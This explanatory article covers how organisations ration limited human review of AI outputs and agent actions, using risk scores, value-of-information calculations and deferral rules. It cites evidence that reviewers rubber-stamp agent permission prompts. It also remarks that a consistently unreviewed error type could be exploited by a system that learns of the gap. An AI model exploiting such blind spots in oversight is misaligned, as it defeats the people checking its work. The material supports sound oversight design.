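# How to allocate scarce human review and correction in AI oversight

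## What human reviewers of AI can check, and why they cannot check everything

In human review of AI, a person checks an AI system's output and corrects or blocks it if it is unacceptable. Organisations use human review for chatbot answers, program code, medical predictions and the commands issued by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating software tools). In many of these settings, the system produces far more than the available people can read, so organisations need a rule for which items a person sees first and which go out unread. The rule has to work within a review budget, the amount of human checking available in a period, counted in items or minutes.

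As a running example, suppose a service gives 1,000 answers a day, 50 of which are wrong, and its staff can review 100 a day.

The best numbers on the shortage of human review come from software development. In code review, a second engineer reads a change before it joins the shared codebase. Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace without much planning because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. An agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than before.

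*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change submitted by a Meta engineer grew by 105.9% in lines of code over one year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. If both figures describe the same pool of changes, each developer now sends roughly three times as much code to review as a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

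Less direct evidence from outside Meta points the same way. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 people in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds that large AI gains in writing code shrink by the time software reaches release. It estimates an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, far enough below 1 that extra AI work does little to make up for missing human work.

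When human review is scarce, people may keep approving everything but read less of it, so no backlog appears. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the share of changes without detectable AI use that received a human review stayed near 80%. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level on those changes, and to 36% on changes with traces of AI use. Comment counts are a rough proxy for attention, since cleaner code would also draw fewer comments. Still, the drop fits Bodkin and colleagues' argument that the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm human oversight well before the output becomes too difficult for people to judge, which had long been researchers' worry.

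### What a reviewer looks at

The review unit is whatever a person sees at one time, usually a finished output such as one of Meta's code changes or a chatbot's answer to a question about a company's accounts.

People can step in earlier when the AI is an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and in its manual mode it asks permission for single actions such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans but only 3% of the permission requests. The requests add up to dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, and Anthropic suspects that many users click through them by reflex. The low rejection rate alone does not prove this, since most commands are harmless.

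Reviewers can check each step of a model's reasoning, which shows them where an error occurred and not just that the final answer is wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people read model-written solutions to mathematics problems line by line and marked each line as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong step. The project collected 800,000 of these labels on 75,000 solutions and used them to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning.

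Software has since taken over much of this labelling. *LeanPRM* (2026), for instance, uses a proof checker, a program that verifies formal proofs line by line, to find the first step that lacks a justification. People then check the machine's labels. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), they checked 450 step labels and corrected 46, about one in ten.

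Some models also let a person change an internal variable, a value the model computes on the way to its answer. Such a change is called an intervention. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts human-readable features, called concepts, and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained one on knee X-rays. It estimates ten concepts, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and uses them to grade the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist sees that a predicted bone spur is an image artefact, they can overwrite that one value, and the model recomputes the grade.

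Checking a few parts of an item can be nearly as informative as checking all of it. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) had AI models score scientific manuscripts on ten aspects, such as novelty and rigour, and added human judgments on only some of them. Adding human judgments on three well-chosen aspects predicted a paper's overall review score nearly as well as adding them on all ten. A language model had extracted these judgments from existing reviews, so the results could be worse with live reviewers.

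Reviewers can read smaller units of an AI's work faster and locate a fault more precisely. But smaller units leave out context, so a reviewer may not see that a command that looks routine on its own belongs to a plan that no one would have approved.

### Correcting, teaching and measuring

People review AI output to correct individual items, to train the model, or to measure how often the system errs. The best items to review depend on the purpose.

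When the goal is correction, the most useful items to review are those that are probably wrong and that a reviewer can fix. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two wrong answers. One looks highly suspicious, but it claims more than the evidence supports, and a reviewer would have to work out what the correct claim should have been. The other looks only moderately suspicious, but its error is a wrong number that a reviewer can quickly correct from the cited table. A reviewer with time for only one does more good by fixing the number.

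Reviewing an item can help train a model even when nobody needs the item corrected. Lightman and colleagues used problems with known answers, so a corrected solution was of no use to anyone. They selected "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which their current process reward model rated highly even though the final answer was wrong. The model had to have misjudged at least one step in each solution, so the labels were likely to improve it. In a smaller experiment, where a large model replaced the human labellers, this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as selecting solutions uniformly.

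To measure an error rate, reviewers need a sample that represents the whole stream, including the majority of answers that are fine. If the service draws 100 of its 1,000 answers at random, it will find about 5 wrong ones and estimate an error rate near the true 5%. If it instead reviews the 100 most suspicious answers and finds 30 wrong, 30% is six times too high as an estimate for the whole stream. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) warned in *Active Testing* that testing a model on the cases where it is least certain will tend to overstate its average loss, and that the overstatement is larger for more overconfident models.

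Their remedy is to draw test cases at random with known probabilities, which are higher for cases where they expect a large loss, and then weight the results to remove the skew.

Evaluation teams face the same choice when software can score every response and people can judge only a few. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) rates a selection method by how closely it recovers the scores and rankings that full human annotation would have produced. When the budget covers many separate tasks, *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) assigns more labels to the tasks where human answers vary most after allowing for the AI's prediction, with adjustments for importance and cost. A task where the AI is always off by the same large amount therefore needs few labels, because a handful is enough to estimate the offset, though the task would be among the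 most urgent for someone correcting answers one at a time.

### From score to correction

Rules for choosing what to correct mostly follow the same steps: scoring the units, ranking them, inspecting the highest-ranked first, correcting the faults, and measuring the faults that were missed. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes a short version for data labelling. One model labels the data, and another estimates the probability that each label is wrong. People review a sample chosen using that estimate, within a fixed budget, and their labels replace the wrong ones.

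A risk score is an estimate of the probability that a unit is wrong or harmful, and a priority score determines the order of review. The two can be identical, but a priority score may also account for the stakes and the cost of a review. The next section gives a formula for this.

A risk score is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated score gives each of 200 answers a 0.3 probability of being wrong, about 60 of them should be wrong. Ranking answers by risk does not require calibration, because a score that doubles every true probability still puts them in the same order. Calibration matters when deciding whether a review is worth the effort, because that depends on the probability itself.

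Meta's Diff Risk Score, which predicts whether a code change will cause a production incident, shows how much ranking can help reviewers. Adams and colleagues give the example of a setting that flags 10% of changes and captures 60% of those that cause incidents. If the service's ranking is equally good, the 100 answers it ranks as most likely to be wrong will contain 30 of the 50 wrong ones, compared with about 5 in a random 100. The other 20 wrong answers will be among the 900 that nobody reads.

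A reviewer who reads a wrong answer may not notice the fault. The catch rate is the probability that they do. At a catch rate of 80%, reviewers correct 24 of the 30 wrong answers they read and miss the other 6. Those 6 and the 20 wrong answers that nobody read still reach users. The exposure is the share of faulty outputs that reach users after review, here 26 out of 50, or 52%.

| How the service picks its 100 reviews | Wrong answers reached | Corrected at an 80% catch rate | Still exposed |
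|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5 | 4 | 46 (92%) |
| By the ranking | 30 | 24 | 26 (52%) |
| By a perfect ranking | 50 | 40 | 10 (20%) |

Reviewers may catch fewer than 80% of the wrong answers they check. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their permission requests, and 13.6% of them stopped it. Anthropic published the result while promoting an automatic replacement for these requests, and responding to permission requests is a different task from checking answers. But if the service's reviewers also caught only 13.6% of errors, they would correct about 4 of the 30 wrong answers that the ranking put in front of them, the same number that attentive reviewers would correct by working in random order. A later section explains why attention falls.

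The catch rate also depends on how much effort goes into each review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on AI reviewers, which checked faulty drafts with a limited number of lookups. They caught no faults without lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all with nine. The study did not test human reviewers, but its figures can illustrate the choice between checking many answers briefly and fewer answers thoroughly. Suppose the service has capacity for 900 lookups. Without a ranking, one lookup on each of 900 answers would catch about 14 faults, and nine lookups on each of 100 answers only about 5. With the ranking, nine lookups on each of the top 100 would catch all 30 faults there, while single lookups could catch no more than 16 even if all 50 wrong answers were among the 900. On these figures, thorough reviews catch more faults than brief ones only if the ranking is good.

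A reviewer may notice a fault but be unable to correct it. Repairability is the probability that the available evidence is enough to correct a fault the reviewer has noticed. In Park and colleagues' benchmark, the sources were enough to correct all 60 answers with altered numbers but none of the 60 that overstated the scope of a finding. The running example sets repairability at 100%. If it were 75%, reviewers would correct 18 answers instead of 24, and would have to withhold the other 6 or pass them to someone with better evidence.

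With all three quantities in place, and counting only corrections, the exposure is

exposure = 1 − (share of faulty outputs reached × catch rate × repairability),

which for the ranked queue gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.52. Published figures do not always include every factor. The simplest measure that Park and colleagues use counts only the wrong answers left unreviewed. It would put the service at 40%, as if every wrong answer that a reviewer opened were dealt with.

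The service's own staff would not see these totals, only their records of 100 reviews and 24 corrections. To learn about the 20 wrong answers in the unread 900, they have to use some of their reviews on answers that the ranking placed low. The 6 wrong answers that reviewers passed are harder to find, and require a second reader or planted faults like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

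## How to calculate what one review is worth

A review is worth something only if it could change what happens to an answer. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, if one learns something before making it.

The method is much older than AI oversight. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000, first published in 1961) applied probability and utility to sampling problems, in which each observation costs money and may not improve the decision that follows. In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2014) trace the use of value of information in decision analysis to Howard's 1966 work.

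### A perfect reviewer

The easiest case to calculate is a reviewer who never makes a mistake:

value of perfect information = E[max over acts of utility] − max over acts of E[utility]

An act is anything the decision-maker could do, utility is a number for how good the result would be, and E is the probability-weighted average over everything that might be true. In the first term, the decision-maker picks the best act after learning the truth, while in the second they have to pick one act without knowing it.

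Suppose the service in the running example gains 1 by releasing a right answer, loses 10 by releasing a wrong one, and gets 0 for holding an answer back. If p is the probability that an answer is wrong, releasing it unread is worth (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p, on average. So without reviews, the service should release answers with a risk below 1/11 (about 9.1%) and hold the rest. With a perfect review, it releases the answer only if it is right, which is worth 1 − p on average. The value of the review is the difference between 1 − p and the value of the better choice without one. This difference is 10p when the risk is below 1/11 and 1 − p when it is above.

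A perfect review is therefore worth 0.5 at 5% risk, 0.91 at 1/11 (about 9%), 0.5 at 50% and 0.1 at 90%. At 5%, the service would release the answer without a review, so the review helps only in the rare case that the answer is wrong. At 90%, the service would hold the answer, so the review helps only in the rare case that it is right. The value peaks at 1/11 because releasing and holding do equally well there. The model is most uncertain at 50%, but a review there is worth little more than half as much as one at 1/11.

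### An imperfect reviewer

Real reviewers miss faults and sometimes reject good answers. Let s be the catch rate and f the probability that a reviewer rejects a right answer. If the service follows the reviewer's verdict, then

gain over releasing unread = 10ps − (1 − p)f

gain over holding unread = (1 − p)(1 − f) − 10p(1 − s)

The review is worth the smaller of these two gains. If either gain is negative, the review is worth nothing, because the service could do at least as well by ignoring the reviewer.

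If the reviewer catches 80% of errors and raises no false alarms, the value of a review falls from 0.5 to 0.4 at 5% risk, and from 0.91 to 0.73 at a risk of 1/11. At 50% risk it falls to zero, because the service would hold the answer whatever the reviewer said. An answer that passed the review would still have a one in six chance of being wrong, which is too high to release it.

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method by Pauker and Kassirer that gives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, a doctor should not treat the patient even after a positive test, and above the upper one they should treat even after a negative one. If the service's reviewers catch 80% of faults and wrongly reject 5% of good answers, the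 thresholds are at about 0.6% and 32% risk of a fault. A review outside that range can't change the decision, so it has no value even if it is free.

The thresholds depend on how bad a wrong answer is, which people find hard to quantify. In the tuberculosis studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, most physicians said they would not treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20% to 50%. Calculations from the harms of the disease and of its treatment put the threshold at around 2% to 3%. A service that relies on asking its managers how harmful an error is could be off by a similar factor.

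The value of a review also depends on what the service would otherwise do with the answer. Of the 100 answers that the ranking puts first, 30 are wrong. Suppose the service knows only that each has a 30% risk of being wrong. Releasing them all unread would gain 70 and lose 300, for a total of −230. Holding them all unread would bring the total to 0. Reviewing them at an 80% catch rate would bring it to +10, which is 240 better than releasing them all but only 10 better than holding them all. With perfect reviewers, the total would be 70 better than holding them all.

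### Reviews that cost more than they save

A review should also be worth more than the reviewer's time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads fields from financial documents. If the software's reading is correct with probability q, an error costs L, a review costs c and a reviewed field is still wrong with probability r, then review beats immediate acceptance only when

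q < 1 − r − c/L

If an error costs 10, a review costs 0.2 and 4% of fields are still wrong after review, a person should check only the fields that have less than a 94% chance of being correct. A field with the service's average error risk of 5% would not qualify.

This rule gives every reviewed field the same final error rate, however reliable the software was. That suits reviewers who redo the work, for example by typing in the number themselves. Such reviewers can lower accuracy. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulates an environmental AI system that defers some cases, meaning it hands them to a person. Without review, the system was 92.7% accurate. Deferring as if the reviewer were perfect raised accuracy to 93.6% when the reviewer was right 95% of the time, but lowered it to 91.3% when the reviewer was right 90% of the time. Review could lower accuracy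 because the system treated the reviewer's answer as final instead of weighing it properly.

Weaker reviewers can also increase the number of reviews an organisation needs. *READY or Not* (2026) calculated how many cases AI agents would have to pass to people to reach a required level of reliability. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. At 80%, 311 of the 496 agent policies sent every case to a person.

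### Repairing an answer as well as blocking it

So far, a reviewer who finds a fault can only withhold the answer. If they can also correct it, the service gets the same 1 it earns from a right answer. With a perfect reviewer who can correct every fault, the service always gets 1, so the review is worth 1 − max(0, 1 − 11p). That equals 11p when p is below 1/11 and 1 when p is higher.

| Risk | Best choice without a review | Perfect reviewer, can only block | 80% catch rate, can only block | Perfect reviewer, can also repair |
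|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Release | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 9.1% (1/11) | Either | 0.91 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 50% | Hold | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90% | Hold | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 |

Repair barely changes the value of a review at low risk, where most of the benefit comes from avoiding the loss of 10. At 90% risk, repair makes a review ten times as valuable. The peak in value disappears, so reviewing an answer that is almost certainly wrong becomes as worthwhile as reviewing a finely balanced one, provided the reviewer can fix it.

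A failed correction still uses the reviewer's time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) counts that time in a simulation of reviews for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. In its combined approach, people check the cases an AI has flagged and also do ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. An ordinary review can still catch an error that the AI misses, but nobody looks at a flagged case again if the correction fails. Failed corrections therefore weaken the combined approach more than missed flags do.

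### A score for ranking reviews

Calculating the full value of information for every answer is often impractical, so organisations can use a simpler score. Suppose unread answers always go out, and a wrong one does harm h. A review prevents that harm only if the answer is wrong, the reviewer notices, and the reviewer can repair it. The expected harm prevented is

risk × catch rate × repairability × harm

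If the catch rate is about the same for every answer, it does not affect the order and can be left out. Because reviewers have a limited number of minutes, what matters is the harm prevented per minute:

priority score = risk × repairability × harm / cost

Park and colleagues use this formula. They note that it measures expected benefit only if the risk score is calibrated, repairability and harm are measured on meaningful numerical scales, and the losses from different answers can be added together. Ranking by risk alone is the special case in which the other three factors are equal for all answers.

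Multiplying by repairability also assumes that a wrong answer does its full harm if the reviewer cannot repair it. That would be true if the reviewer had no power to block it. If they do, the score can put answers in the wrong order. Suppose answer A has an 80% risk and a repairability of 10%, answer B has a 40% risk and a repairability of 90%, and reviewers catch every fault. With the payoffs used above, their reviews are worth:

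| What the service does | Review of A | Review of B |
|---|---|---|
| Releases unread answers; reviewers can repair but not block | 0.88 | 3.96 |
| Releases unread answers; reviewers can repair or block | 8.08 | 4.36 |
| Holds both answers unless someone reviews them | 0.28 | 0.96 |

The simple score is proportional to the first row and favours B. Once reviewers can block answers, A is better, because blocking a wrong answer saves 10 and repairing it adds only 1 more. If the service would hold both answers anyway, B is better again. An organisation needs to decide what happens to unread and unrepairable answers before it chooses a score.

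### Fitting reviews into a budget

Working down the list from the highest score gives the best total when every review takes the same time, but it may not when the times differ. Suppose a reviewer has 10 minutes. One review takes 6 minutes and prevents 9 units of harm, or 1.5 a minute. Two others take 5 minutes each and prevent 7 units each, or 1.4 a minute. A reviewer who starts with the highest score does the 6-minute review, has no time for either of the others, and prevents 9 units. Doing the two shorter reviews instead would prevent 14.

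This is a knapsack problem, which involves choosing indivisible items of different sizes and values to fill a limited space. Sorting by value per unit of size is a greedy method because it takes the item with the highest ratio at each step without considering how the rest will fit. It would always find the best selection if a reviewer could do part of a review for a proportional part of the benefit.

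Greedy selection usually loses little when the budget covers many reviews. Its total falls short of the best possible by at most the value of the first review that does not fit, so a service that does about 100 reviews a day loses at most about one review's worth. The loss matters more for a team with time to read only two or three long agent plans, but a team that small can compare all the combinations.

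### Reviews of related items

The score treats each review's value as independent of the other reviews, which is often wrong. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, because each is probably worth less once the commuter has the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, because neither predicts rain very well alone, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

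Whether two reviewers are substitutes or complements can depend on the answer's risk. Suppose two people review an answer independently, and each catches 80% of faults and raises no false alarms. Together they miss 4% of faults. At 5% risk they are substitutes, because the first is worth 0.40 and the second adds only 0.08. At 50% risk they are complements. One reviewer is worth nothing, as shown above, but both together are worth 0.30, because an answer that passes two reviews is safe enough to release. Reviewers who tend to miss the same faults would add less.

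Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove a general version of this in *All Substitution Is Local*. If no result from one source of information could change the decision, consulting that source never lowers the value of a second source and sometimes raises it. In their numerical example, with three possible states and three possible acts, two sources that bear on the same close decision are worth 2.5 each, but after the decision-maker consults one, the value of the other drops to about 0.09. At a different starting belief, consulting a source that is worthless alone raises the value of the other by a quarter.

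Methods that pick reviews one at a time can fail when reviews are complements. Krause and Guestrin give a case in which a correct label scores 1, a wrong label scores −3 and no label scores 0. Two independent checks are each right three times in four. Either check alone is worth 0, but the pair is worth 6/16, so a greedy method that evaluates one check at a time would have no reason to pick either. Chen and Waggoner show that, with complements, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best result without an exponentially growing number of calculations. With substitutes, efficient algorithms can guarantee at least 1 − 1/e of the best result, or about 63%, within a budget.

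That guarantee extends to reviewers who choose each item after seeing the results of the previous ones. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) calls a problem adaptive submodular if the expected gain from any item never rises as the reviewer selects other items and sees their results. If the expected gain is also never negative, a policy that always picks the item with the highest expected gain, given the results so far, achieves at least 63% of what the best possible policy would. The guarantee weakens gradually as the estimates get worse. A policy that always picks an item with at least half the highest available expected gain still achieves at least 39%. When some items take more effort to review than others, the policy picks the item with the highest expected gain per unit of effort.

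Whether a review queue meets the condition depends on how corrections spread. Suppose 20 answers quote the same table, and there is a 10% chance that the table is wrong, which would make all 20 answers wrong. If correcting the table fixes every answer, reviewing one answer is enough, and reviewing the other 19 adds nothing. The gain therefore falls after the first review, as the condition requires. The service should update its scores after each review so that it does not check the same table 20 times.

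If reviewers have to fix each answer separately, finding one wrong answer raises the risk of the other 19 to 100%. This increases the gain from reviewing them, so the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the service can review 20 answers and also has plenty of unrelated answers with a 12% risk. A greedy policy would review only the unrelated answers and expect to find 2.4 wrong ones. If the service instead reviewed one answer from the table first, then the other 19 if it was wrong or unrelated answers if it was right, it would expect to find about 4.

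### How well the calculations work in practice

Some of the evidence comes from AI agents that must decide when to ask their user a question, which also takes up a person's time. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it. Without any tuning, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned baselines across four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking.

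*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) found the opposite when it added a value-of-information test to a policy that already limited the agent's requests. The agent made about as many requests as before, but its reward fell by 4.5 points. The paper's standalone value-of-information policy scored a question by how much the answer was expected to raise the probability of the most likely interpretation of the user's request. An agent can become much surer of what the user meant without changing what it does. If the added test used the same measure, this could explain some of the lost reward.

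Park and colleagues tested the priority score on 720 answers built from two public datasets, TAT-QA (questions about financial tables and text) and SciFact (scientific claims with evidence). Half of the answers were right and half contained one of five kinds of planted error. The review budget was 20%, or 144 answers, and each review used the same share of it. One queue ranked answers by risk score alone. The other ranked them by the same risk score multiplied by repairability and harm, using values looked up for the predicted type of error.

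The two queues found almost the same number of wrong answers. Ranking by risk left 0.605 of them unreviewed, and ranking by the priority score left 0.600, which was the lowest share possible with 144 reviews and 360 wrong answers. But the risk queue contained only about 43 wrong answers that could be corrected from the sources, while the priority queue contained about 102. As a result, the share of wrong answers still exposed after repair was 0.881 with the risk queue and 0.716 with the priority queue.

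The gain was very uneven across types of error. These are the results for the priority queue in one run:

| Type of error | Assigned repairability | Assigned harm | Share left unreviewed | Correctable from the sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered number | 1.00 | 1 | 6.7% | 60 of 60 |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 50.0% | 60 of 60 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 78.3% | 32 of 60 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 62.5% | 0 of 120 |
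| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 100% | 0 of 60 |

Reviewers checked none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding. A low score may be reasonable for any one of these answers, but if nobody reviews this type of error, any person or system that learns of the gap can exploit it.

The main objection to the study is that Park and colleagues assigned the repairability values themselves instead of measuring them on people. They also decided which types of error counted as correctable, and the two sets of choices largely agree. So a queue that favours altered numbers, for example, will do well on a test in which altered numbers can always be fixed. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the benchmark as a way to separate risk from review value, not as an estimate of what human reviewers would achieve.

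The researchers also tested how much their result depends on the assigned values. When they changed the values at random by up to 0.1, the priority queue always left less exposure after repair than the risk queue. With changes of up to 0.3, it did so 84.3% of the time. When they raised both components of every repairability value by 0.2, the priority queue left more exposure than the risk queue, 0.888 against 0.881. This increase moved wrong conclusions, which have the highest harm and could never be repaired, ahead of altered numbers in the priority queue. The priority queue's advantage also shrank, from 0.165 to 0.077, after the researchers stripped telltale phrases from the answers.

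The study's measure also excludes the benefit of blocking a wrong answer that the reviewer cannot repair. If reviewers could block every wrong answer they opened, a better measure would be the harm done by the wrong answers that nobody opened. The share of assigned harm left unreviewed was 0.549 with the risk queue and 0.668 with the priority queue. Ranking by risk alone does better on this measure because the priority queue passes over serious errors that are hard to fix.

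## Choosing which outputs and running agents a person should see

To calculate what a review is worth, a service must estimate, before anyone reads an answer, the probability that it is wrong. It can use four signals: the probability the model assigned to its own answer, the agreement among repeated answers, the model's stated confidence, and the grade from an AI rater, which is a model that grades other models' outputs.

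### Signals that an answer is wrong

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability based on the text so far. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73, but thirty give 0.04, so long answers look doubtful just because they are long. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities removes most of this effect. A harder problem is that the probability measures how likely the model was to write those words, not whether they are true. A common misconception may score higher than a correct answer whose probability is split among five natural phrasings.

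A probability can also become less reliable without anyone noticing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI in medical diagnosis, including an outside evaluation of a sepsis model that hospitals were already using. The evaluation found a problem that routine use had not revealed. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, which means it had a 63% chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, compared with 50% for guessing.

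To measure agreement, the service runs the same question through the model several times with some randomness, groups answers with the same meaning, and calculates the share in the largest group. If seven out of ten answers give the same figure, agreement is 0.7. This avoids the phrasing problem but takes ten times as much computation. It exposes errors that vary between attempts, such as a guessed date, but not errors the model makes every time.

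Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, since the service only has to prompt the model for a number or allow "cannot tell" as an answer. But the same model produces both the answer and the number, so whatever causes a false answer can also cause high stated confidence in it.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports tests relevant to both of these signals. AI models compared pairs of short answers on five yes-or-no criteria, such as correctness and concision. In 200 of the pairs, each answer was better on at least one criterion, and the instructions did not determine a winner because they did not explain how to weigh the criteria. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol saw each of these pairs in both orders and could reply that the comparison was undetermined. It still named a winner in 176 of 400 presentations, and in 119 of those it did not mention the extra assumption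 this required. When a different prompt told it to withhold a verdict whenever the criteria conflicted, it never named a winner. That prompt also changed the reply format, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference, but how much doubt a model expresses clearly depends on how the service asks.

A service that sent people only the pairs with inconsistent verdicts would have found 30 of these 103 unsupported choices. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in only one of the two orders for those 30 pairs, and chose the same answer in both orders for the other 73. In a related test, six smaller models had explicit instructions not to decide by counting criteria. All 577 of their choices that stayed the same in both orders went to the answer that won on more criteria.

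An AI rater reads a question and its answer, usually with a rubric (a list of criteria), and grades the answer or picks the better of two. It can catch errors that the answering model makes every time, as long as it doesn't make the same ones. But it can misjudge an answer and then reason correctly from that misjudgment. Pan and colleagues selected 23 pairs of longer answers for which four people agreed that each answer was better in some respect. The raters were supposed to withhold a verdict in such cases, but GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid attempts, and three open-weight models did so in 25 of 46, 35 of 46 and 25 of 29. Each verdict followed correctly from the rater's own scores on the individual criteria, so checking the raters' logic would not have revealed a fault. The sample is small and deliberately difficult, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary work.

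People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any rater can predict one person's judgment. Pan and colleagues predicted each person's overall preferences from that person's own scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and got 16 of 2,707 wrong. When they used the average scores of three other people instead, they got 780 wrong, or 29%. A rater that matched the average person perfectly could therefore still predict poorly what a particular reviewer would reject.

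A service can test the calibration of any of these signals on its own answers by having people check a random sample at each level of confidence. Suppose 400 answers have a stated confidence of 95%, but the check suggests that 60 of them, or 15%, are wrong. The service can then treat "95%" as 85%. This corrects the average, but the service needs a different signal to find the 60 wrong answers, because all 400 have the same stated confidence.

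### Testing review orders on a fixed budget

Pan and colleagues also compared how many errors reviewers would find if they used different rankings to choose the same number of outputs to review. They used HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared two AI responses on four criteria and then named an overall winner or a tie. A simple rule gave each response a point for every criterion it won and picked the response with more points as the winner. Of the rule's 26,710 verdicts, 487 were the opposite of the person's overall choice, and another 1,548 named a winner where the person had called a tie. The main comparison allowed 2,222 reviews, or 8.3% of the verdicts.

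| What goes to the front of the queue | Opposite verdicts found | All errors found, including ties |
|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Smallest difference in points | 26.7% | 23.2% |
| Any conflict between criteria | 44.6% | 20.0% |
| Two criteria against one, with the fourth tied | 54.0% | 23.7% |
| Risk learned from past errors with the same pattern of scores | 53.2% | 32.2% |
| Risk learned by logistic regression | 53.8% | 32.5% |

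Ranking verdicts by the smallest difference in points resembles sending people the cases where a model is least sure. It did poorly at finding verdicts opposite to the person's choice because it treated two kinds of close result as equal. About 6,800 verdicts had a one-point difference. In 2,222 of them, two criteria favoured one response and one favoured the other, and Pan and colleagues' counts imply that 11.8% of these were opposite to the person's choice. In the rest, one response won on a single criterion and tied on the other three, and only about 3% were opposite.

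The two learned rankings used errors from an earlier release of the dataset. They were no better than the two-against-one rule at finding opposite verdicts at the main budget, which suited that rule because it exactly equaled the number of two-against-one cases. With a budget of 1%, the learned rankings found 13% to 14% of the opposite verdicts, while the two-against-one rule found 6.5%. At 20%, they found about 76% and the rule found 60%. The learned rankings also found more errors at every budget when ties counted, so a service that has records of past errors should probably use a learned ranking.

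The test used criterion scores from people, so it does not show how well these rankings would work if the scores contained an AI rater's mistakes. It also measured how many errors reached the queue, not whether reviewers would correct them.

### From refusing to answer to asking a person

All of these rankings are meant to find cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. Chow published an early rule of this kind in 1970, which lets a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) refuse to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and d for a refusal, the classifier should refuse when its probability of error exceeds d. With d at 0.1, it would refuse every case with more than a 10% risk of error.

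This works if every refusal costs the same. When the classifier defers to a person instead, the cost depends on how likely that person is to get the case wrong. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, describe how researchers have handled this. In 2018, Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which trains a classifier together with a rule for handing over cases and counts the person's mistakes as well as the AI's:

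loss = P(the AI keeps the case and is wrong) + P(the person gets the case and is wrong)

The best rule is then to defer to the person whenever they are more likely than the AI to be right. This loss is hard to minimise directly, so researchers train on a smoother substitute. Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that the substitute used by Madras and colleagues was inconsistent, meaning it might not lead to the best rule even with unlimited data. They proposed one that would. Verma and Nalisnick then found that the new substitute could give miscalibrated estimates of the person's chance of being right.

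Training the two parts together can leave the classifier poor at handling the cases it would pass to a reviewer, and it has to answer those cases itself if the reviewer is away. Alves and colleagues therefore train the classifier separately.

### Deferral when people have limited time

Learning to defer treats each case separately, so it may send people more cases than they can handle. Let a be the probability that the AI gets a case wrong and h the probability that the person does. Sending the case to the person reduces the expected number of errors by a − h, so

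expected errors = sum of a over all cases − sum of (a − h) over the cases sent to a person

If people can take only B cases, they should take those with the largest positive values of a − h. Any other choice leaves out a case with a larger difference than one it includes, and swapping the two would reduce the expected errors.

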